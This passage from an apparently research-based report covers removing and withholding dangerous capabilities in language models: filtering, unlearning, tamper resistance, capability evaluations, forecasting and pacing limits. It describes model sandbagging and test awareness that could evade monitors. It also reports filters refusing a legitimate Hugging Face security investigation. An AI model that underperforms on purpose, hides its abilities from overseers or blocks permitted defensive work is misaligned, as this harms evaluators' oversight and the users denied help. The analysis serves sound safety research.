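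Ward, Hu and colleagues (2026) provide the closest evidence in *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL*. They used gradient routing during reinforcement learning, on models with up to 8 billion parameters, to confine a habit of cheating on tasks to an added module. Deleting the module nearly eliminated the cheating in their main test. This is encouraging, but the cheating was a tendency learned in post-training, whereas a developer withholding virology has to confine knowledge learned in pretraining. They also found only weak evidence that absorption explained the result.

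Abilities that depend on general reasoning may be the hardest to confine. The researchers trained GRAM's cybersecurity module on academic papers about security, networks and operating systems, and tested it by measuring how well the model predicted similar papers. They also trained the core on 2.4 billion tokens of ordinary code. Switching off the module could therefore make the model worse at predicting security papers but not much worse at finding bugs and working out how to exploit them.

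Better labels might not solve this, because the skills that hacking shares with ordinary programming come from millions of harmless examples. Routing all of those into the cybersecurity module would leave the core bad at programming. Roland and colleagues accept that a clean separation may be impossible when a dangerous capability overlaps heavily with useful ones. To find out whether this is true of hacking, they would need to take a GRAM model strong enough to write exploits, train it further in ordinary programming, and then test it with the cybersecurity module off.

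## Can a capability be erased after training, and does it stay erased?

Filtering and localisation have to start before or during pretraining, but a developer who finds a dangerous ability in a finished model can still try to train it away, which is called unlearning. This can push scores on hazardous questions close to what guessing would give while barely lowering most other scores. In most tests, however, a modest amount of further training brought much of the ability back.

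### Damaging one capability and protecting the rest

Most unlearning methods minimise a sum of two terms:

$$L = L_{\text{forget}} + \lambda\, L_{\text{retain}}$$

The first term falls as the model gets worse at the withheld capability. The second rises if the model gets worse at anything else, and $\lambda$ sets the second term's weight. The simplest method, gradient difference, reverses ordinary training on the dangerous text and continues it on the rest. MaxEnt, the method in the GRAM comparison, instead maximises the model's uncertainty about the dangerous text.

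Representation Misdirection for Unlearning (RMU) works on the model's internal activity instead of its outputs. Li, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *The WMDP Benchmark*, introduced it together with the WMDP test. It minimises

$$L = \mathbb{E}_{\text{forget}}\big[\lVert h_\theta(t) - c\,u\rVert^2\big] + \lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{retain}}\big[\lVert h_\theta(t) - h_0(t)\rVert^2\big]$$

Here $h_\theta(t)$ is the output of one chosen layer for token $t$, as a list of numbers, and $h_0(t)$ is the same layer's output in the original model. The direction $u$ is chosen at random and stays fixed during training, and $c$ is a large number. The first term pushes the layer's output for every dangerous token towards the same point, $c\,u$. The second term keeps its output for harmless tokens close to the original.

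Suppose the layer produces only two numbers, $u$ is (0.6, 0.8) and $c$ is 10. If the layer's original output was (1, 3) for "influenza" and (2, 1) for "anthrax", training pushes both towards (6, 8). Later layers then receive nearly the same large, meaningless signal for both words. If the original output for "harvest" was (3, 2), it should stay there.

Li and colleagues used biology papers and passages from software documents as the dangerous text, and Wikipedia articles as the harmless text. The table shows scores before and after RMU. All the tests are multiple-choice with four options, and MMLU is an exam covering many subjects.

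| Model | WMDP biology | WMDP cybersecurity | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B | 63.7% → 31.2% | 44.0% → 28.2% | 58.1% → 57.1% |
| Yi-34B | 75.3% → 30.7% | 49.7% → 29.0% | 72.6% → 70.6% |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 74.8% → 34.0% | 52.0% → 30.8% | 68.2% → 67.1% |

Three older methods did much worse on Zephyr-7B. The best of them lowered the biology score only to 43.8%, and it also lowered the MMLU score by seven points.

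The MMLU averages hide damage to knowledge close to the withheld capability, as with version C in the invented pathogen-design example. RMU also removed knowledge of introductory virology and computer security, which the researchers had wanted to keep. They didn't try to remove chemistry because they were unsure that the benefit would outweigh the harm to useful knowledge. *Feature-Selective Representation Misdirection for Machine Unlearning* (2025) proposes a more selective successor to RMU.

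WMDP measures dangerous knowledge only indirectly. Its questions cover precursors and components of hazardous knowledge and exclude anything too sensitive to publish. A private set contains 122 of the excluded biology questions, and models scored about the same on these as on the public ones, both before and after unlearning. This suggests the public questions are a reasonable proxy for more dangerous facts, though not for the skill of using them.

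At first the removal looked thorough. Simple classifiers trained on the altered models' internal activity picked the right answers only slightly more often than chance. An automated search for prompts that would bring out the removed knowledge ran for more than seven hours on Yi-34B without success, though the researchers tried it on only one question from each field.

### Hidden or removed?

RMU changes only three layers, so any knowledge stored in the others remains. *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?* (Deeb and Roger, 2024) counts a fact as removed if the model's parameters would have been the same, apart from random variation, had the fact been different. For example, the World Health Organization was founded in 1948. If the parameters would have been predictably different had it been founded in 1949, the model still contains the date, even if it answers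 questions about it badly.

To test this, they took facts that can't be worked out from one another, such as the years of unrelated historical events. They applied unlearning to all of the facts, fine-tuned the model on four-fifths of them, and tested it on the remaining fifth. Training on other facts couldn't have taught the model a fact it had lost, so a correct answer suggests that the fact was only hidden.

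They tried this mainly on Llama 3 8B with three methods: RMU, gradient difference, and training on wrong answers. Each round of fine-tuning used 628 facts and held back 157. They compared the altered model with the original after both had received the same fine-tuning:

$$\text{recovery rate} = \frac{\text{accuracy of the altered model on the held-back facts}}{\text{accuracy of the original model on the held-back facts}}$$

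For knowledge from pretraining, the recovery rate was at least 88% for every method when unlearning lowered the score on retained subjects by no more than 5%. This rate slightly overstates how much knowledge survived, because guessing alone gives a score of 25%. If the original model scored 60%, for example, a recovery rate of 88% would mean a score of 52.8%, or about 79% of the original's advantage over guessing.

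Even when Deeb and Roger applied RMU so strongly that the retained score fell to 25%, the model recovered most of the historical dates. Invented birthdays, which they had taught the model by fine-tuning, were easier to remove. Gradient difference and training on wrong answers brought the recovery rate for those below 35%. A developer who tests an unlearning method on freshly taught facts may therefore overestimate how well it works.

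The test works for facts but not for skills, because nobody can divide a skill like programming into pieces so separate that practising some teaches nothing about the others. Low recovery also wouldn't prove that the facts were removed, since a method might hide each one in a different way.

Doshi and Cooper Stickland's *Does Unlearning Truly Unlearn?* (2024) found that even training on unrelated data almost completely restored the performance lost to RMU and one of the older methods. *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities* (2025) reports that testers could reverse every unlearning method they tried on hazardous biology, and that fine-tuning was especially effective.

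### Several hundred steps

In the 2026 Singapore Consensus, Casper and Mindermann report that the leading methods designed to withstand adversarial fine-tuning resisted only several hundred steps of it when independent teams tested them. The figure comes from a review by Casper and colleagues, who note that developers of these methods often claim resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of training examples.

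The two figures are closer than they look, because each step usually uses several examples. At eight examples per step, 300 steps use 2,400 examples. Resisting several hundred steps still gives a published model little protection, since even several thousand steps may take only minutes and cost tens of dollars. The filtered models in *Deep Ignorance* withstood up to 10,000 steps.

Unlearning is more useful when the developer keeps the weights private and controls who may fine-tune the model, because an attacker who can only send prompts has fewer ways to bring hidden knowledge back. Li and colleagues had this setting in mind and suggested keeping the original model for approved users. Rathi and Radford later suggested much the same for filtering. A developer who sells fine-tuning as a service would still have to apply unlearning again after each customer's training.

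### Training a fresh model to imitate the altered one

Even when unlearning makes a model behave as though it never had an ability, the ability can remain. In *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) showed this with two models of 100 million parameters, one trained on English and Korean and the other only on English. They trained the bilingual model to copy the English-only model's output probabilities until the two matched almost exactly. Then they trained both on Korean for 500 steps. The bilingual model learned it much faster, so its parameters still held something useful for Korean that no longer showed in its outputs.

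A third model, which started from random parameters and learned to copy the same outputs, was about as slow to learn Korean as the English-only one. It learned only from those outputs, so it couldn't pick up the knowledge of Korean that remained in the bilingual model's parameters.

A developer doesn't normally have a model that never learned the dangerous subject, but can make a substitute by unlearning. Lee and colleagues applied an unlearning method to the bilingual model and trained a new model to imitate the result. The new model was much slower to relearn Korean, and in some cases nearly as slow as a model trained on perfectly filtered data.

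A model trained to imitate a teacher also copies the teacher's faults. In a second experiment, the researchers tried to remove multiplication and division while keeping addition and subtraction. MaxEnt cut accuracy on multiplication and division from 87% to about 1%, but accuracy on addition and subtraction also fell, from 87.5% to about 80%. RMU did worse, with 7% accuracy on multiplication and division and 62% on addition and subtraction. The model that imitated the RMU model was less resistant to relearning.

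Training a fresh model is expensive, so the researchers also tried damaging the altered model and repairing it by imitation:

$$\theta_{\text{damaged}} = (1-\alpha)\,\theta_{\text{altered}} + \alpha\beta N$$

$N$ is random noise, and $\beta$ sets its strength. When $\alpha$ is 0, the model is unchanged, and when $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are both 1, none of the original model is left. More damage made relearning slower but took longer to repair. At the strongest setting, the repaired model resisted relearning as well as one retrained on perfectly filtered data. This took 60% to 80% as much computation as retraining, and only 0.01% of the pretraining data needed labels.

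Results were weaker on Gemma-2-2B, a public model with about 2 billion parameters. The researchers could afford to repair it with only 300 million tokens, or 0.015% of what Google had used to train it. With $\alpha$ at 0.25, its MMLU score fell from 55% to 49%. With $\alpha$ at 0.6, the value they had used on the small models, it fell to 25%, which is no better than guessing. The milder damage slowed the relearning of WMDP material, but once the loss of general knowledge is counted, the method was about as good as its rivals. Lee and colleagues blame the short repair, and a large developer could test this with a longer one.

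For a leading model, 60% of the cost of retraining is an enormous sum, far more than filtering costs. Imitation makes most sense when the developer already plans to distil an existing model into a smaller one. Unlearning first would then add little to the cost, but the large original would keep the dangerous ability, and the developer would have to guard that model.

### Making harmful fine-tuning fail

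Another group of methods prepares a model for the fine-tuning that attackers may attempt after its release. Some are meant to keep the fine-tuning from improving the dangerous ability. Others are meant to make the fine-tuning damage the model, so that an attacker who gets the dangerous knowledge is left with a system that can no longer do much with it. Peter Henderson and colleagues called such systems "self-destructing models" in 2023.

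A common approach is to practise against simulated attacks:

1. The program copies the model and briefly fine-tunes the copy on dangerous material.
2. It measures how well the copy now does on that material.
3. It adjusts the original so that the same fine-tuning would have achieved less, while keeping the original good at everything else.

In outline, the developer minimises

$$E_{\text{retain}}(\theta) - \lambda\, E_{\text{forget}}\big(A(\theta)\big)$$

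where $E$ is the model's error and $A(\theta)$ is the set of parameters after the simulated attack. Tampering Attack Resistance (TAR), from 2024, is the best-known example. RepNoise, from the same year, adds noise to the model's internal activity on harmful text, which should leave an attacker less to build on.

Independent tests have been discouraging. Deeb and Roger tried many fine-tuning settings on a model supplied by RepNoise's designers, and the best recovered as much accuracy as fine-tuning an unprotected model did. Lee and colleagues found that RepNoise resisted some kinds of further training but not others, and that its protection had declined markedly by 500 steps. They couldn't find settings for TAR that kept the model reasonably good at other things. TAR's designers had already reported that one low-compute form of fine-tuning defeats it.

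Casper and colleagues think a likely reason these methods fail is that developers simulate too few kinds of attack. A model trained to resist one kind of fine-tuning may have no defence against another. Methods that do survive repeated fine-tuning tend to remove much of the model's general knowledge and fluency. The researchers suggest simulating a wider variety of attacks, training for longer, or starting during pretraining, but they also think that training a finished model may never suppress some knowledge well enough to withstand fine-tuning.

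### Does missing information guarantee slow recovery?

A model that truly lacks some knowledge won't necessarily be slow to acquire it, even if hidden knowledge explains fast recovery. Rosati, Carbo and colleagues proved this in *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* (October 2026). Domenic Rosati, the first author, had also led the work on RepNoise.

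They argue that information describes what a model contains at release, while the speed of relearning depends on how its outputs respond to small changes in its parameters. Two models can give identical outputs but respond very differently to such changes. For example, a model that multiplies its input by two parameters, $a$ and $b$, will multiply by 6 whether $a = 2$ and $b = 3$ or $a = 6$ and $b = 1$. Suppose both versions are trained to multiply by 7, using an input of 1 and a step size of 0.01. After one step, the first multiplies by 6.13 and the second by 6.37, a change nearly three times as large.

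The formal claim concerns certificates, meaning guarantees that an attacker will need at least a certain number of steps. Let $I$ be the mutual information between the model's internal response to a question and the right answer. It is zero when the response reveals nothing about the answer. A certificate based only on information would be a function $B$ such that

$$B(I) \le \tau$$

for every model with that amount of information, where $\tau$ is the number of steps the attacker needs. Rosati and colleagues show that $B(0)$ can't be more than 1, which makes the certificate worthless.

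Their proof uses a model with one parameter, $a$. The input $x$ is either +1 or −1, the right answer is $x$, and the model outputs $ax$. At release $a$ is 0, so the model always outputs 0. Its error is $\tfrac{1}{2}(a-1)^2$, whose gradient at $a = 0$ is −1, so one training step of size 1 moves $a$ to 1 and makes every answer right. The same holds if $a$ is 0 because a filter kept all examples of the task out of training.

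Missing information doesn't guarantee fast recovery. Suppose a model outputs $abx$, where $a$ and $b$ are trained weights. It contains no information about the answer when $a = 0$ and $b = 1$, or when both weights are zero. Gradient descent can recover the answer in one step in the first case, but in the second the model never improves because the gradient is zero.

### The experiment on filtered models

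Rosati and colleagues then rewrote the parameters of the strongly filtered and unfiltered models from *Deep Ignorance* without changing either model's outputs. They fine-tuned all four versions, original and rewritten, on 1,173 WMDP biology questions for 293 steps, three times each, and tested them on 100 other questions.

| Model | Steps to reach 60% on training questions (median) | Final score, training questions | Final score, new questions |
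|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered, as released | 125 | 68.9% | 60.0% |
| Filtered, as released | 150 | 58.5% | 45.3% |
| Filtered, rewritten to learn faster | 125 | 69.3% | 54.0% |
| Unfiltered, rewritten to learn more slowly | 225 | 61.5% | 42.7% |

Rewriting the filtered model let it catch up with the unfiltered one on the training questions, and rewriting the unfiltered model made it learn more slowly than the filtered one. The researchers conclude in their introduction that the tamper resistance in *Deep Ignorance* is an artefact of how the parameters were written, and that filtering may provide little or no tamper resistance.

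The results don't support such a strong conclusion. On new questions, which test knowledge better than questions the model has just practised, the faster filtered model closed only 59% of the gap. The researchers also didn't try to speed up the unfiltered model. By their own argument, a fair comparison would use the fastest version of each model, and the unfiltered one might then have regained its lead.

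The test is also a weak measure of biology knowledge, since the filtered model's 45.3% after fine-tuning is about what it could get by always choosing the longest answer. Some of the model's later gain could come from learning how the questions are written. With 100 new questions, a difference of a few points could easily be chance. Training for 293 steps on exam questions is a much smaller attack than the one in *Deep Ignorance*.

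The paper's discussion section is more careful and says the result limits what can be certified, not how useful filtering or unlearning is. The result gives no reason to think that filtered models contain the missing facts. A developer who has filtered the training data can still say that the model wasn't trained on the removed documents, but can't infer from this alone how many steps of fine-tuning it will withstand. Testers have to measure that, and they should also test equivalent forms of the model that learn faster.

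The theorem also assumes that the attacker already has the dangerous material, and it covers only how quickly the model learns from it. Deeb and Roger's test covers an attacker who lacks some of the facts and hopes to get them from the model. Removing the information still helps against that attacker, because rewriting the parameters cannot supply a fact that neither the model nor the attacker has.

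## How would a developer notice a dangerous gain in time to stop it?

Filtering, localisation and unlearning can all leave part of a withheld capability behind, and general improvement can strengthen what is left. A developer therefore has to keep testing a model as it trains, and stop or restrict it if the capability becomes too strong. Tests are much better at showing that a model has an ability than at showing that it lacks one. In July 2026, Anthropic judged that Opus 5 couldn't stand in for a world-leading weapons specialist, even though the model had done notably well on most of the company's automated biology tests. The judgement rested mainly on a few small experiments and a comparison with Mythos 5.

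### Arguing from inability

An argument from inability holds that a model is safe in some respect because it can't do the harmful thing, whatever it tends to do and whoever is using it. To make the argument, a developer has to do the following:

1. Set a threshold before testing, by describing the unacceptable ability and who would use it. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI developers, gives the example of helping people with basic technical backgrounds to create and deploy chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.
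2. Choose a test that anything with this ability would pass. The most direct one is a simulation in which novices attempt the core steps of an attack, some with the model and some without it. A cheaper "rule-out" test uses an easier task, on the reasoning that a model that fails it can't do the real thing either.
3. Elicit the ability as strongly as a realistic user could. If the developer plans to publish the weights, that includes fine-tuning, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss.
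4. Repeat the test on snapshots (copies of the model saved during training) and leave a margin below the threshold.

The margin has to cover both weak elicitation and the time between tests. If the threshold is $T$ points, the developer needs

$$s + e + r\,t < T$$

where $s$ is the latest score, $e$ is what better elicitation could add, $r$ is the rise in the score per week of training, and $t$ is the number of weeks until the next result. With a threshold of 60, a score of 40 looks comfortable. But if outsiders could get 8 more points out of the model, and the score is rising by 3 points a week with four weeks to go, the sum is already 40 + 8 + 12 = 60. Weekly tests would bring it down to 51. In practice the developer has to guess $e$ and $r$, and a sudden jump would make the guess for $r$ useless.

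### Why a failed test is weak evidence

Many AI companies have made if-then commitments to add protections or stop if a model crosses a threshold. These commitments rely on capability evaluations to show when a model has crossed one. Open Philanthropy, a funder of AI safety research, has argued that the evaluations are not on track to do this.

Part of the problem is that a model can have an ability and still fail the test. Suppose a developer starts out thinking that the model has the ability with probability $p$, and a model with the ability fails the test with probability $q$. If models without the ability always fail, the probability after a failed test is

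$$P(\text{able} \mid \text{failed}) = \frac{pq}{pq + (1-p)}$$

If $p$ is 50% and the model fails a test that an able model would fail only 10% of the time, the probability that it has the capability falls to 9%. If an able model would fail the test 60% of the time, the probability falls only to 38%.

Weak elicitation is the most common reason for a high $q$. Anthropic calls drawing out a model's full scientific usefulness "a challenging and error-prone process even for expert researchers". On ExploitBench, just telling Opus 5 to keep trying whenever it stopped early raised its average from 9.62 flags to 10.14. The number of attempts matters more. Anthropic gave each model eight attempts at its biological design tasks. A model that succeeds on 20% of attempts has about a 17% chance of failing all eight, but a user who tries 30 times will almost certainly get a success.

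A model can also recognise that it is being tested and behave differently. Anthropic found elevated awareness of testing in Opus 5, though less than in some other recent models, and tried to counter it by using real codebases in its alignment tests. In capability tests, the main worry is sandbagging, where a model deliberately underperforms. Bengio and colleagues described this in models that expected high scores to trigger restrictions. Anthropic monitored Opus 5 for sandbagging and found none. For its biology tests, the company also used a "helpful-only" version of the model, without safeguards, so that refusals wouldn't lower the scores.

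Neither precaution would reliably catch a model that hid its abilities well. Monitors depend partly on reading a model's reasoning, and the system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 (Anthropic, 2026) describes that model's reasoning as denser and harder to interpret than that of earlier models. Fine-tuning the model on correct answers is a stronger check, as it was for unlearned models.

Once a model easily passes a test, the developer can no longer use that test to argue that the model lacks a dangerous capability. Anthropic used to rely on a set of AI research tasks for this purpose, but Opus 5 beat the top human threshold on all but two of them. In one task, it made code run 449 times faster, and a 300-fold speedup represents about 40 hours of human work.

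One of the two remaining tasks also shows that a single failure can be weak evidence about a model's general ability. Opus 5 failed the time-series forecasting task with an error of 5.68, above the limit of 5.3, while the older and generally weaker Opus 4.7 had passed with 4.78.

### Anthropic's chemical and biological thresholds

Anthropic's safety policy has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches CB-1 if it can significantly help people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain known kinds of these weapons and use them to catastrophic effect. A model reaches CB-2, which concerns new weapons, if a well-resourced team could use it in place of one of the few world-leading specialists through the whole process from design to release.

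For CB-1, Anthropic no longer relies on the argument that its models lack the capability. It finds it hard to determine with full confidence whether Opus 5 has the capability, so it treats the model as though it does, as it did with the weaker Sonnet 4.6. It applies filters, access controls and security against theft of the weights, which make the exact answer less important.

For CB-2 it does still argue that the model falls short. These are the automated tests it ran for both thresholds:

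| Test | Threshold | Mark for notable ability | Opus 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two long virology tasks | CB-1 | 0.80 | 0.802 and 0.872 |
| Virology questions with images | CB-1 | 0.221 (expert average) | 0.59 |
| Designing DNA that evades suppliers' screening | CB-1 | 10 of 10 pathogens | 7 of 10 |
| Modelling and designing RNA sequences | CB-2 | 75th percentile of 57 specialists | Exceeded |
| Predicting whether altered virus shells assemble | CB-2 | Score of a protein model | Exceeded |

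Anthropic treats the two CB-2 tests as early indicators. They measure skills that are necessary but not sufficient for designing a new pathogen. Failure would have given Anthropic a good argument that Opus 5 couldn't design one, but the model passed, so the tests can't support that argument.

Anthropic instead argued from Mythos 5, which it had judged to fall short of CB-2, and it considered Opus 5 weaker than Mythos 5. Both steps are uncertain. Anthropic found Mythos 5 poor at open-ended ideas and at recovering from serious mistakes, but called the CB-2 verdict "much less clear" than for earlier models. It thought that Mythos 5 could materially improve an expert team's chances of developing a new weapon and might already replace world-class experts in a few areas. It therefore gave the public version, Fable 5, filters that block advanced biological research.

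The evidence that Opus 5 is weaker than Mythos 5 comes largely from the small protein-design trial, in which Opus 5 checked its own work excessively. It also did slightly worse on most measures of the RNA task when both models had 24 hours and could study earlier attempts. Anthropic ran no uplift studies or expert red-teaming on Opus 5, reasoning that it was no more capable than Mythos 5. That reasoning is somewhat circular, because such tests would have been a good way to find out whether it was.

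It is also unclear whether the protein trial revealed a lack of capability. Opus 5's excessive checking looks more like a propensity, and an experienced user might get around it by dividing the project into short tasks or doing the checking themselves. The trial is therefore decent evidence that Opus 5 is less useful to someone who leaves it alone for a day, but weaker evidence about what a skilled team could do with it.

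### Forecasting from general ability

Forecasts could give a developer more warning than tests alone. Zeng and Papailiopoulos predicted missing test scores only for models that already existed. *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues, 2025) compared six methods for predicting the scores of future AI agents. Some methods predict a test score directly from a model's release date or training compute. Others first predict general ability, for example the first factor in a principal component analysis, and then use it to predict the score. The researchers backtested the methods by using older data to predict results that were already known.

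A two-step forecast can go wrong at either step. Even the pace of general progress can change, as when the best score on Epoch AI's Capabilities Index rose almost twice as fast from April 2024 as in the two years before. Epoch AI also fitted several candidate curves and compared how well each predicted data not used in the fitting. It found strong evidence of acceleration in three of four measures, apparently because of reasoning models.

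Epoch AI estimates that the best score has risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for other models. After two years, a forecast of 6 points a year would be 16 points too low, which is more than the 11-point gap between OpenAI's o1 (December 2024) and Google's Gemini 3 Pro (November 2025).

Further jumps have followed. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* estimates that Mythos Preview brought more than eight months of progress in two months. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese report on figures that Anthropic published in December, says the company's best internal model in November scored 186.3 on its version of the index, while Fable 5.2, its strongest released model, scored 179.4. This 6.9-point gap is larger than the 4.7-point gap between Fable 5 and Fable 5.1. A developer who tests only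 before release could therefore find a dangerous gain months after its own staff began using the model.

The second step, from general ability to a particular skill, can produce larger errors. Opus 5 was only somewhat above Anthropic's long-term trend in general ability, and the company saw no sign of a further acceleration. Yet its complete exploits on ExploitBench rose from 2 to 99. A developer watching the general index would have known the model was improving but had little reason to expect a jump of that size.

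### Compute, loss and Kaplan's alternatives

Training compute, the number of calculations in a training run, would be a convenient early warning because a developer can estimate it before the run starts. In December 2026, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, disclosed in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that most Claude models released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than $10^{26}$ operations to train. Outsiders had generally assumed that the models took much more compute.

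Kaplan's explanation is that better algorithms now account for most of the growth in capability. If algorithms became three times as efficient each year, a training run of the same size would achieve after two years what used to take nine times as much compute. He thinks that as AI research becomes more productive, a developer might stay at the frontier without using more than $10^{26}$ operations in any one run. It would still need enormous amounts of compute for experiments and for generating training data.

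The LessWrong user backslashN notes in *backslashN's Shortform* (2026) that the figure includes reinforcement learning, which makes it more surprising. But the figure covers "most" models, and a reply there points out that the Mythos and Fable models may have used more.

Kaplan was answering a proposal by OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, to track pretraining loss instead. Loss measures how badly a raw model predicts text:

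$$L = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \ln p_i$$

Here $p_i$ is the probability that the model gave to the actual next token. A model that always gives the right token a probability of one half has a loss of 0.69, and a better model has a lower loss. Perplexity, $e^L$, is the same measure in another form. Developers can measure loss before reinforcement learning begins, when stopping wastes less work.

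Pachocki wants developers to agree on levels of loss that they won't go below until they can understand and monitor their models better. In a passage quoted in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026), he expects further transformative capabilities at a log-perplexity of about 0.68 to 0.70. He doesn't know what they will be, and thinks developers may not be testing for them.

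That level may be close. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026), an analysis for the testing organisation METR, estimates that OpenAI's loss has fallen by about 0.156 a year since February 2026, seven times faster than before. OpenAI's best internal model had reached 0.732 in November, and at the same rate it would take about two and a half months to get from there to 0.70. The philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the acceleration is partly an artefact of measurement. thezvi (2026), who reports Ord's view in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, doubts this but notes that OpenAI used a small set of test data. The post also quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky's observation that nobody had predicted which capabilities would appear at which level of loss.

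Kaplan accepts loss as a research tool but has three objections to using it as a limit. One is that it misses everything a model gains from reinforcement learning. Faisal (2026), in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*, and 机器之心 report his comparison of OpenAI's models, with scores from Anthropic's version of the capability index:

| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
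| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A limit of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, the more capable model. Similarly, three successive Sonnet models from Anthropic had the same loss, 0.279, but their scores on the index rose from 130 to 140.5.

Kaplan also points out that a developer could easily make its loss look worse than it is, for instance by changing how training ends. Customers don't pay for low loss, so the developer would lose almost nothing by doing this. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) agree in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* that developers could game the measure, but they would still welcome a limit as one part of a larger scheme. Loss is also difficult to compare between companies, because each measures it on its own data and divides text into tokens differently.

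Kaplan's remaining objection is that a limit on pretraining would push developers towards smaller models with more reinforcement learning, which he considers more dangerous. Among four recent Claude models, scores for misaligned behaviour in an automated audit fell as the pretrained model got larger, from 3.19 for Haiku 5.5 to 2.67 for Fable 5.2. Kaplan calls this result preliminary because Fable 5.2 was also the most aware of being tested.

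He would keep loss as an early warning and add an index of finished models' capabilities, tests of whether models can evade monitoring, and a measure of how much AI is speeding up AI research. Outside evaluators working inside the companies would check the figures and test unreleased models.

A capability index is harder to game, since a developer would have to make its products worse or lie about them. But a fixed limit would need a stable scale, and Anthropic recalculates the whole index whenever it adds models or tests. In July, Anthropic put Mythos 5 at 161.3, with an error range of 157.3 to 165.4. Kaplan's December figures put Fable 5, which has the same weights as Mythos 5, at 169.9. An index also can't replace tests of a withheld capability, because Opus 5 and Mythos 5 had nearly the same index score in July but differed greatly in their ability to write exploits.

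### Skill at AI research

A model that is good at AI research could speed up gains in every other capability, including those its developer has withheld. This skill would also be very hard to leave out of a good programming assistant, because much AI research is programming.

A model crosses Anthropic's threshold if it meets either of two conditions. The first is that Anthropic's models could fully replace its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, meaning within a factor of five. The second is that AI could dramatically accelerate the pace of AI progress, which Anthropic checks by looking for a sustained doubling of that pace. Anthropic concluded that Opus 5 met neither condition. The tests it used to rule out these capabilities were saturated, so it relied most on the experience of its staff, who had used the model extensively and didn't find it close to replacing them.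 It also used internal measures of productivity, which it publishes only in part, for competitive reasons.

A sustained doubling in the pace of progress would give a late warning, because if Anthropic waited six months to confirm it, the company would already have made a year's progress at the old pace. The cause of an acceleration is also hard to identify. After the jump to Mythos Preview, Anthropic interviewed the people involved and attributed the gains it could identify to human research, but admitted that this was the evidence it was "least able to substantiate publicly". Todd similarly judged in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that AI had made researchers noticeably more productive, though probably not enough to speed up progress greatly.

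Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes publishing how much of a company's research is done by AI, how well people oversee the company's AI agents and how it divides its computing power. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has also suggested that companies wait a set number of days after training a new frontier model before using it for AI research. This would give testers time to examine the model before it could help build its successor.

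Anthropic put a filter on Fable 5 for outside users that detects requests about developing leading language models, such as building pretraining pipelines or designing AI chips. The filter is meant to let most AI research through. Anthropic worried about helping other developers build equally risky systems without comparable safeguards, though it was uncertain how severe this risk was. The restriction also suits Anthropic commercially and does not slow the company's own research.

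Anthropic revised this safeguard on 11 June 2026, two days after releasing Fable 5. The chat applications now pass a blocked request to the latest Opus model and notify the user. Programmers who call the model directly get a refusal with a reason, unless they have set up a fallback. The system card's changelog describes the safeguard as "no longer different in nature" from Fable 5's other filters. Anthropic also removed a footnote about the alignment of models that had the earlier version, and specified that the concerns about the model's welfare applied only to that version. These edits suggest that the original safeguard changed how Fable 5 itself behaved.

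The fallback limits users only to the extent that the model receiving the blocked requests is weaker. At release, that model was Opus 4.8, which was clearly weaker. Six weeks later the latest Opus model was Opus 5, and Anthropic rated its AI research skills as comparable to those of Mythos 5. Unless Opus 5 had a similar filter, users whose requests Fable 5 blocked could then get almost equally good help from the fallback.

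## Would anyone choose limited systems, and could rules require them?

Withholding a capability, or blocking it with filters, takes it away from honest users as well as attackers. After an AI agent broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts open AI models and datasets, in July 2026, leading American models refused to help with much of the investigation. Developers who limit their models also risk losing customers to rivals, some of whom let anyone download the weights. If a rival soon supplies the missing capability, the developer loses money and the limit may protect people for only a few months. Several proposals would therefore limit AI systems by law, but most restrict computing power or the pace of development and don't define a narrow system.

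### What defenders lose

The attack on Hugging Face left a log of more than 17,000 events. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) explains that the security team wanted language models to reconstruct the timeline, list the passwords and keys the attacker had touched, and separate real damage from decoys. To do this, the team had to give the models large amounts of malicious code and real attack commands. They first tried models that run on their developers' servers, but filters blocked the requests because they couldn't distinguish an investigator from an attacker. The team then ran GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, on Hugging Face's own machines. The analysis took hours instead of the usual days.

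Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, told Forlini (2026), in *Hugging Face says it resorted to a Chinese AI model*, that attackers already use AI agents without guardrails, so "defenders need the same capabilities", and that open models are the fastest way to provide them. His business is built around open models, and he had opposed restrictions on them before. In its more moderate written account, the company rejects the conclusion that hosted models shouldn't have safeguards, and advises defenders to choose and check a model they can run themselves before an attack happens. Running GLM-5.2 in-house also kept the stolen credentials from leaving the company, so some security teams might prefer an open model even if hosted ones never refused requests.

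The models that refused were Anthropic's Opus and Fable, according to *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (Forlini, 2026). Filters stopped the work, so the incident is direct evidence only of how blocking access can hinder defenders. Leaving the capability out of the model might have hindered them less, because reading a log requires recognising an exploit, while an attacker has to write one. The two skills are separable to some degree, since Opus 5 found flaws nearly as well as Mythos 5 but turned fewer of them into working attacks. A developer could put looser filters on a model that was bad at writing exploits. But if the developer had removed everything about hacking from the training data, the model might not have recognised the malicious code at all.

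### Lost customers

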